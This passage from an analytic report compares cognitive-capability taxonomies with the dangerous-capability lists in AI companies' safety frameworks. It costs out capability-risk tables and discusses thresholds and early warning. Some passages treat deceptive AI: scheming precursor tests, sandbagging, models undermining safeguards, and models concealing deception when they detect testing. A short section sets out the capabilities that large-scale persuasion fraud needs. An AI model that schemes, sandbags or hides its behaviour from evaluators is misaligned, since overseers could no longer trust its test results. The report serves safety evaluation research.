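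| 18 | 262,143 | 969 | 4,845 | 855 |
| 45 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 15,180 | 75,900 | 5,175 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20,825 | 104,125 | 6,375 |

One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about a year and a half to finish the 15-category version and 58 years to finish the 50-category version.

David suggests using AI to speed up the analysis, which is realistic for pairs and triples. With 50 categories there are 416,500 judgements to make, not many more than the roughly 350,000 that GPT-4o made when it rated questions for Prunty and colleagues. Accuracy is a bigger problem. If nearly all the correct answers are "no" and the AI wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, the 15-category table would contain about 110 false links between capabilities and risks, and the 50-category table more than 4,000. People would have to find these errors without a set of correct answers to check against.

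The hours needed also depend on the list of risks. Each added risk takes 140 hours with 15 categories and about 5,200 with 50. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, provides a list of risks, but some don't suit this method. Environmental harm, which includes data centres' energy use, depends on the amount of computing and not directly on what a system can do. A table of one system's capabilities would not capture harm from interactions among several AI systems. The entry "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" combines eight abilities, from deception to self-proliferation, so asking which capabilities enable it is partly circular. Splitting it into eight risks would add 980 hours to the 15-category version.

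### Finding only the smallest sets

An assessor can skip most combinations if extra capabilities never make a harmful task harder. If planning and theory of mind are enough for some harm, then planning, theory of mind and spatial reasoning are enough too. The assessor then needs to find only the minimal sets, which are sufficient combinations that become insufficient if any capability is removed. Finding one sufficient pair settles the quarter of all combinations that contain it for that risk.

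An assessor can find a minimal set quickly. They start with a system that has every capability on the list and assume that it could cause the harm. They then remove one capability and judge whether the system still could. If so, they leave that capability out; if not, they put it back before trying the next one. The capabilities that remain after one pass through the list form a minimal set. Each risk takes one judgement per category, so the time now rises in proportion to the length of the list. For 20 risks, the work takes 75 hours with 15 categories and 250 hours with 50.

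However, the procedure finds only one minimal set for each risk, and removing the capabilities in a different order may reveal another set that could lead to the same harm. In the worst case, a single risk could have 6,435 minimal sets with 15 categories and more than 10¹⁴ with 50. Real risks presumably have far fewer, but an assessor who stops after a few passes cannot be sure of having found them all.

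The shortcut also fails for some kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread use. For many kinds of misuse, an assessor can reasonably assume that more capability never hurts the attacker. But an extra capability can prevent a malfunction. A system that gives medical advice without recognising when it is guessing is dangerous, and better metacognition would make it less so. GovTech's *Capability Risks*, a table from Singapore's government technology agency, includes several risks of this sort, such as plans that don't meet the user's requirements (under planning) and "overthinking" (under reasoning). For these risks, an assessor has to check which capabilities are missing or badly used, and a set of capabilities that is sufficient for the harm can stop being sufficient when another is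 added.

### When capabilities come in degrees

The counts so far treat each capability as either present or absent. ADeLe and similar methods instead rate each capability from 0 to 5, so a pair has 25 combinations of nonzero ratings and a triple has 125. With 15 categories, the 560 pairs and triples become 59,500 combinations.

The method of removing capabilities still works with levels. The assessor starts with every capability at level 5 and lowers each one as far as possible. Finding the lowest sufficient level takes at most three judgements for each capability, because first asking whether level 2 is enough leaves only three levels to choose from. The result is a minimal profile, such as level 3 for planning and level 4 for theory of mind, which an early-warning system could use directly.

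| Method, for 20 risks | Hours with 15 categories | Hours with 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair and triple, present or absent | 2,800 | 104,125 |
| Every pair and triple, at every level | 297,500 | 12.4 million |
| One minimal set per risk, present or absent | 75 | 250 |
| One minimal profile per risk, with levels | 225 | 750 |

Checking every pair and triple of 15 categories at every level takes almost three times as long as a yes-or-no check of every pair and triple of 50. An assessor who searches for minimal profiles can use both levels and a long list of categories with less than half a year's work. But each judgement will probably take longer than 15 minutes, because it is harder to decide whether a harm requires level 3 or level 4 of theory of mind than whether it requires theory of mind at all.

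### Large-scale fraud on two lists

Someone could commit fraud by using a language model to persuade many strangers to send money. A coarse list of capabilities could be ADeLe's seven broad abilities, and a fine list could be the 11 elemental scales into which Zhou and colleagues divided them. The table gives plausible minimal sets of capabilities for three versions of this fraud.

| What the model does | Coarse list | Fine list |
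|---|---|---|
| Rewrites or translates a message that a person composed | Comprehension and expression | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Composes one persuasive message for everyone | Comprehension and expression; mind modelling | Verbal expression; mind modelling |
| Conducts a separate conversation with each victim | Comprehension and expression; mind modelling; metacognition and critical thinking | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression; mind modelling; identifying relevant information |

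If the list of risks has a single entry for "fraud by persuasion", the coarse analysis gives one minimal set, containing only comprehension and expression. Nearly every language model has some of that ability, so the warning would apply to almost all of them. The fine analysis gives two minimal sets, from the first two rows, but most language models would have the capabilities in both. The conversational version, probably the most worrying, drops out of both analyses because its set contains a smaller one that is already enough for some fraud. To keep it, the assessor has to list it as a separate risk, so a finer list of capabilities is of little use without a finer list of risks.

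When conversational fraud has its own entry, the fine list has a clear advantage. The coarse category of metacognition includes calibration, or knowing what one does and doesn't know. A model committing fraud has little need for calibration, and confident bluffing may even help it, but it does need to notice which of a victim's remarks matter. A single metacognition score could therefore understate the danger of a model that notices these remarks but is badly calibrated.

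A search limited to pairs and triples would find the coarse version but miss the fine one, which has four members. Dividing categories more finely tends to make minimal sets larger. Including groups of four in the search would add about 6,800 hours with 15 categories and more than a million hours with 50.

Assessors also need to take some care in distinguishing fine categories. Zhou and colleagues separate attention and scan, which is finding something one already knows to look for, from working out which information is relevant. If the model also had to search thousands of profiles for people who met a given description, the assessor would add attention and scan to both lists. Neither list has a category for memory, although a fraud that lasts for weeks requires keeping track of what each victim has heard. Ordinary software could store that record, so an assessor has to decide whether to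 count a capability that a tool supplies.

Neither list covers the number of conversations a system can hold, which is what makes the fraud large-scale. Suppose a human fraudster talks to 20 people a day and persuades one in 100. That is one victim every five days. A model that holds 10,000 conversations a day and persuades only one person in 1,000 would have ten victims a day, 50 times as many. The model could do far more harm than the human even if it were worse in every category on the list.

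The warning would also come too late for some kinds of fraud. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors have already used AI-generated content to deceive and defraud people. A developer could hardly remove this combination of abilities, since it also makes a model useful for customer service or tutoring. The analysis can still help the developer choose which safeguards to test, such as limits on the number of accounts one customer can run.

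### Knowledge, bodies and permissions

David covers only cognitive capabilities. He divides any task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and argues that knowledge cannot create a risk by itself because information has no effect until someone or something processes it. But an AI system usually has a human user who can supply the reasoning, so a model that can only recall facts might still give a competent but untrained person the one piece of information they lacked.

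Other attempts to link capabilities to risks give knowledge a larger role. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) maps the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to capabilities and propensities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it treats the model's knowledge of those fields as the primary component. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on laboratory troubleshooting. Troubleshooting takes reasoning as well as knowledge, but David's scheme would assign the same risks to two models that reason equally well, even if only one knew any virology.

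David also argues that physical capabilities are relatively easy to control and monitor. An inspector can see a robot and lock it in a room, whereas nobody can see a model's reasoning ability directly. But a system can affect the physical world without a body, by sending instructions to a machine or asking a person to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, points out that even a narrow capability can matter when it works through a powerful interface. For example, a mediocre planner with access to a company's payments may be more dangerous than an excellent one that can only write replies.

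Access of this kind is neither knowledge nor a physical or cognitive capability, so it does not fit into David's division. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* puts it in a category called affordances, which includes access to tools and resources, speed and scale, and how the developer releases the system. The taxonomy has separate categories for capabilities, for specialised knowledge and for the areas of life in which harm occurs.

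An assessor could defend David's shorter list by assuming the worst, that the system's users know everything relevant and will give it every permission. That is sensible for a model that anyone can download and modify, but for a model inside one company's software it would exaggerate many risks and hide that removing a permission may be the easiest safeguard. However, adding six affordances as ordinary categories alongside 15 capabilities would raise the number of pairs and triples to check from 560 to 1,540. It takes less work to describe a particular deployment first and then look for the minimal sets within it.

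### Judging what a risk requires

Working out what each combination of capabilities enables is at least as hard as working out which capabilities a dangerous task strictly requires. David acknowledges that the second question is hard and hopes to avoid it by asking the first. But a capability is necessary for a risk exactly when every sufficient combination includes it, so anyone who could fill in the whole table correctly could identify the necessary capabilities from it.

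People also tend to give similar answers about quite different tasks. Prunty and colleagues surveyed workers and found a "shared cognitive core" of a few capabilities that were important in nearly every occupation. Occupations differed mainly in secondary capabilities, and even warehouse and logistics workers gave spatial reasoning and navigation only about two extra points out of 100. Most work may in fact rely on the same core. But if assessors judge risks in the same way, they will link nearly every risk to planning, memory and language, and a longer list will help only if they can judge the secondary capabilities reliably.

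There is little evidence that early warning based on such judgements works. As part of its autonomy tests, AISI tracks what it calls precursors, skills that come before hazardous capabilities. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has checked whether precursors predict scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to the title of its July 2025 research note, listed in LessWrong's *AI Evaluations*, its precursor tests had limited power to predict the results of its scheming tests. One disappointing result doesn't rule out the approach, since Apollo may have picked the wrong precursors or tested them badly, but any assessor could make those mistakes.

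Longer minimal sets also make missed warnings more likely. Suppose a model has every capability in a set, and a test detects each one 90% of the time, with independent errors. An alarm that goes off only when all of them are detected will do so 81% of the time for a set of two and 66% for a set of four. Lowering the thresholds would catch more dangerous models but cause more false alarms. Choosing good thresholds requires knowing how capabilities combine. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, wrote in early 2025 that researchers do not yet understand the relationships between capabilities.

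*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action if a suitable workflow combines them. A model at level 3 in planning and in programming might complete a task judged to require level 5 if software checks its work and lets it try again. Assessors who want to use minimal profiles as warnings therefore have to test some of them on a complete system, including its tools.

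### Maps built from risks and from incidents

Most published maps avoid the combinatorial problem by starting from a short list of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes six, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of human control, and traces each step by step from the initial hazard to the harm. This shows where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence, which a list of required capabilities does not. *Bench-2-CoP* also starts from risks, because the EU's Code names four systemic risks without linking them to specific capabilities. It makes these links through structured discussion among experts, and connects loss of control to a cluster of abilities that includes self-replication and contributing to AI research, which are closer to dangerous activities than to mental abilities.

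GovTech's table pairs each risk with one capability at a time, so 15 capabilities and 20 risks require only 300 judgements, or 75 hours at the earlier rate. It also cites a paper, case study or article for each risk, so readers can check the reasoning. This kind of table cannot show a harm that requires two capabilities together, such as persuasion that depends on both language and an understanding of the victim.

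PRA for AI comes closest to David's plan. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the result would be. Assessors follow a system's capabilities forward to possible harms and trace harms back to the properties that enable them. Working in both directions could limit the confirmation bias that worries David without requiring anyone to examine every combination. The website has the upper levels of the taxonomy but not yet the examples of specific hazards.

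*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses 1,901 reported AI incidents rather than imagined scenarios. It assigns the harm in each incident to one of eight broad capabilities, such as generating content or identifying something. For example, harm from smart glasses whose AI interprets the camera's view counts under "identify". Doubling the number of categories would not double the work, because a coder would still have to read each incident only once.

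Coding incidents this way takes much less work than judging combinations, but it is limited as an early warning because incidents cover only harms that have already happened. The eight categories also describe what a system did, not the abilities it used, so a fake video and a fraudulent conversation would both count as generating content. And because coders choose one capability for each incident, the data don't record which capabilities worked together. Future coders could record every capability that contributed, with little extra work per incident. Assessors could then check whether the minimal sets they had reached by reasoning match the combinations found in real cases.

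## Cognitive categories compared with lists of dangerous capabilities

When AI companies decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, they mostly work from short lists of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These capabilities are defined by the harm they would make possible. Toby Shevlane and colleagues drew up an early list of nine in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and self-proliferation. They also included long-horizon planning and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), which would fit just as well in a cognitive taxonomy.

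### The lists in use

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), has four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", each with a High and a Critical threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers five areas. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four risks. Providers of the most advanced models can follow this chapter to show that they comply with the AI Act.

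| Framework | Date | Main categories | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | 4 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; instrumental reasoning (which could help a model undermine human control) | 5 |
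| EU Code | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | 4 |

As with cognitive taxonomies, the number of categories depends on what one counts. OpenAI's list has three categories if one counts only those it tracks, six entries if one counts thresholds, and eight categories if one includes the five "Research Categories" that it studies but does not yet track. These five are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

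The lists also differ on major harms. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, though it treats its four thresholds as a minimum and can assess other threats in its risk reports. Neither of these two documents has a category for persuasion or manipulation, although OpenAI mentions social-engineering attacks under long-range autonomy. OpenAI does cover harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

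The lists agree on biological and chemical weapons, but this is only weak evidence that these are the right categories, because the lists were not developed independently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

The four risks at the top of the EU Code are all harms, but an appendix also sorts the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Long-horizon planning and self-replication are capabilities, a tendency to hallucinate and discriminatory bias are propensities, and access to tools is an affordance. A provider that follows the Code therefore has to consider some cognitive capabilities as well as the harms.

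### Deciding when to act

A company can set a rule for responding to a dangerous capability more easily than to a cognitive one. OpenAI commits not to release a model with a High capability until it has adequate safeguards. For a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified them. Nobody has a comparable rule for a system that reaches level 4 in planning, since it might use the same ability to organise a wedding or a cyberattack.

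OpenAI had to apply its rule in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It imposed its strictest security controls on work with Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It also paused part of its training of other new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also contributed to the slowdown. No company has reported a similar response to a cognitive score.

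A threshold defined by harm can still be hard to apply. For automated AI research, Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 (three times the computation, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed multiplies it by 9², or 81.

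*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic reached its decision on this threshold. In August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The non-profit evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply the effective scale by about 76 instead of 81, a difference nobody could measure reliably. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

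On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. Outsiders cannot check the decision because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

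OpenAI uses the same category name but a different standard, so it would probably have reached a different answer from the same evidence. It defines self-improvement as Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The two companies measure speed against different baselines, but a doubling would fall well short of a fivefold increase.

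### Warning, explanation and unforeseen risks

Companies can get some warning from a harm-based list by adding lower levels. OpenAI describes its High level for self-improvement, at which each researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant, as an earlier milestone by which it should have made significant progress on safety work. But the warning can still be short. On 7 August, OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, the model already existed and OpenAI had concluded that it was Critical.

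Anthropic lets itself count an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes. This could give more warning, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it. But Zinner reports that the company acknowledges it has in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards.

Cognitive scores could in principle give the earlier warning David hopes for, but no company has published a case in which they did, and Apollo Research's precursor tests were discouraging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. An early-warning system that relied on gradual trends would fail to predict such a change.

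Cognitive categories have a clearer advantage in explaining failures. Suppose a model fails to complete a simulated cyberattack. It may lack knowledge of the target software, or it may find every flaw it needs and then lose track of its plan. An attacker could solve the second problem with a program that stores the plan, so a model that fails this way is closer to being dangerous than the failed test would indicate. Rating the cognitive demands of each stage could distinguish the two cases, which a test that records only whether the attack worked cannot do.

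A harm-based list also leaves out any risk that its makers have not thought of. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- Someone can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not achievable, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
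- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

These criteria keep the list short, but by definition they exclude unforeseen risks. Slow harms also may not meet the last criterion. If a model gradually shifted many people's opinions, the damage might be large without being immediate or clearly irreversible.

Assessors can use a list of general abilities without naming harms in advance. If a new model is suddenly much better at learning from experience, its score for that ability will rise even if nobody has thought of a way to misuse it. The rise gives assessors a reason to investigate that a harm-based list would not. They still have to work out what the improvement makes possible, which takes a lot of work when there are many categories and combinations.

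### What the tests cost

Testing directly for a harm can be expensive, and each new kind of harm needs its own experiment. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The most direct test is to have two groups of novices attempt a harmless substitute task, one group with the model and one without. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, the experiment needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

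OpenAI therefore combines automated tests, which it can run on every new model, with occasional deeper studies to check that the automated tests are still valid. A cognitive battery is also cheap to repeat, and one set of answers yields scores on every category and could inform judgements about many risks. But this comparison leaves out the cost of validating the battery. Before its scores can justify skipping an expensive experiment on a model, someone has to run enough of those experiments to show that the scores predict the results.

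### A rise in deception that a broad score hides

Burnell and colleagues define deception as misleading others by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions, and persuasion as influencing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Both are among the four social skills in DeepMind's taxonomy, where social skills is one of three headings under social cognition.

If an evaluator gives the three headings equal weight, and the four social skills equal weight within their heading, deception makes up one twelfth of the social cognition score. Suppose a new model outperforms 98% of people at deception, up from 50% for the previous model, and nothing else changes. The social cognition score, as an average of these percentages, rises by only 48/12 = 4 points. If the new model is also 48 points worse at cooperation, the score does not change.

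Measurement error makes the rise even harder to see in the social cognition score. Suppose each of the six tests has a standard error of 10 points and the errors are independent. The social cognition score then has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7, so a rise of 4 points would look like noise. On the deception test alone, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, but the rise of 48 is more than three times that, so this less precise test still detects the change easily. The same arithmetic applies to persuasion.

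Harm-based lists can hide such changes too. OpenAI mentions deception only as one example under "undermining safeguards", a category it does not yet track. It also combines biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both, because biological weapons could do more damage. A model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore attract less attention than it should. Anthropic divides the same field by whether the weapons are known or new. This helps it match safeguards to attackers, since novices are the main concern for known weapons and well-funded teams are the main concern for new ones. However, it does not separate chemistry from biology either.

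### Finer categories where the harm is greatest

An assessor could keep most categories broad and divide only those in which a narrow ability could do serious harm. With DeepMind's taxonomy, this might mean reporting the ten faculties and adding separate scores for deception, persuasion and planning. The taxonomy's appendix already divides some faculties more finely than others, but it divides perception most finely, which doesn't suit safety work.

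OpenAI made a similar division in its own list when it split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It explains that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs distinct tests. The same reasoning makes sense for cognitive categories. An assessor should separate two abilities if they could lead to different harms and existing tests can tell them apart.

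Deception easily meets the first condition, because a model that deceives well poses dangers that a cooperative one does not. It is less clear that deception meets the second. Most tests of theory of mind ask what a character in a story believes, and a model can answer correctly without being able to make anyone believe something false. A better test might be a game that players win by hiding their role from the others. But a model that has learned to be honest might play badly because it is reluctant to lie, so its low score would be weak evidence that it can't deceive.

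Dividing some faculties more finely than others also requires knowing where harm is likely, so it shares some of the weakness of a harm-based list. The broad scores offer partial protection, because an unexpected jump in attention or learning would be a reason to test that faculty in more detail. But as in the deception example, a dangerous change may not produce a visible jump. The extra scores should be left out of any overall average, because including them would count the same ability twice.

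### Measuring what a system tends to do

A model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so. Anthropic expects companies to argue at first that their models cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As models improve, that argument becomes harder to make, and companies will need other grounds for confidence, including evidence that a model has no propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic's Risk Report argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

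OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity". This makes sense for judging risk, since a model needs both the ability and the propensity to cause harm by itself. But the two call for different responses. A developer can retrain a model that tends to sabotage its safeguards, while a model that is merely able to do so may need closer monitoring.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put propensities on a scale from −3 to +3, and the band of values that leads to success varies between test items. For example, a system with a preference for red or blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, the band is wider, because a system can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

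Simply multiplying the rising and falling curves described earlier goes wrong for narrow bands. With a steepness of 1 and a band one unit wide, a system exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. In fact, a system that prefers blue will always take the $101. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curves steeper when the band is narrow, and rescale the result so that success is certain in the middle. Write θ for the system's propensity, l and u for the lower and upper limits of the band, r for half its width, a for the original steepness and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Then

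P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²,

where a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

In the earlier choice between $10 for certain, a chance of $30 and a remote chance of $500, the limits for risk aversion were −3 and 1. With a = 1, a system with a risk aversion of 0 chooses well about 90% of the time. That falls to 54% for a system at the upper limit of 1 and to 17% for a system at 2.

They tested the method on four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that mistakes would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 used rubrics to rate the limits of each question's band. Twelve models answered the questions without instructions and under each of seven instructions, which ranged from a strong push in one direction to a strong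 push in the other. The estimate of a model's propensity is the value of θ that makes its answers most likely.

The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructions in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For extraversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. Without instructions, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking, at −2.79, while three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were moderately cautious, at around 1.

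Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict success. They started with ADeLe's 18 ratings of each question and added ratings for three propensities (leaving out colour preference). On six existing benchmarks, this raised AUROC by only 0.0015 when the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, a gain that could easily be chance. When they withheld a whole benchmark, AUROC rose by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. Expanding ADeLe from six measures to 19 had raised AUROC by about 0.005 on new benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks were different, but it suggests that an assessor with a long list of capabilities may gain more from adding a few propensities than from dividing the capabilities further.

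However, the predictor used ratings of the questions, not the models' measured propensities, so the result supports the rubrics more directly than it supports the measurements. The four propensities are also quite different from the ones that worry safety assessors most, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. A multiple-choice test can easily reveal a model's tendency to take risks, but a model that tends to deceive might hide it, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its risk assessment.

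Instructions easily changed the models' behaviour, which also matters for safety. If a user can make a cautious model reckless with a sentence or two, its default caution offers little protection against misuse. Assessments of deliberate misuse should therefore focus mainly on what a model can do and how firmly it refuses. Default propensities matter more when a model acts with little supervision and nobody is trying to misdirect it.

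### Tools and the software around a model

Giving a model more access can make it more dangerous even if its abilities and propensities stay the same. Harm-based thresholds often account for this. OpenAI judged Astra on what it could do "with the right tools and access", and concluded that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A company could cross that threshold by changing permissions, without training a new model.

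Cognitive scores are harder to interpret when a system uses tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its tools, and note that many developers do not disclose how the parts work. But they admit that their approach is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after receiving a calculator. Where the developer allows it, a safety assessor could test the system both with and without its tools. If planning is weak without them and strong with them, the surrounding software is doing part of the planning, and anyone who obtains the model could build similar software. A profile applies only to the configuration that the evaluator tested, so a new tool can make it out of date.

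### The case for cognitive scales and the missing evidence

Cognitive scales could give safety assessors a common measure that harm-based lists lack. Anthropic and OpenAI define dangerous progress in AI research so differently that outsiders cannot easily compare their decisions. If both companies rated the demands of their test tasks on the same scales, outsiders could at least see whether one company's tests required more planning or specialised knowledge than the other's. Anthropic also says that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Demand ratings could help by describing the tasks those evaluations should contain.

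Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive tests can explain failures and guide improvements, but cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. On that view, evaluators should use cognitive scales alongside harm-based tests, and should still run those tests on a model that scores low on the scales.

Nobody has yet shown that a cognitive profile predicts when a model will cross a dangerous threshold. Comparing the profiles of models that have and have not crossed one would require more cases, since Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated as Critical for cybersecurity. Researchers could instead study individual tasks. They could rate several hundred simulated cyberattacks or laboratory problems with ADeLe's rubrics, train a predictor on older models' results, and forecast which tasks a new model will complete. The forecast would have to beat one based on the model's general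 score and a simple rating of each task's difficulty. The study would also show whether ADeLe's ratings work for attacks that take many steps and use tools.
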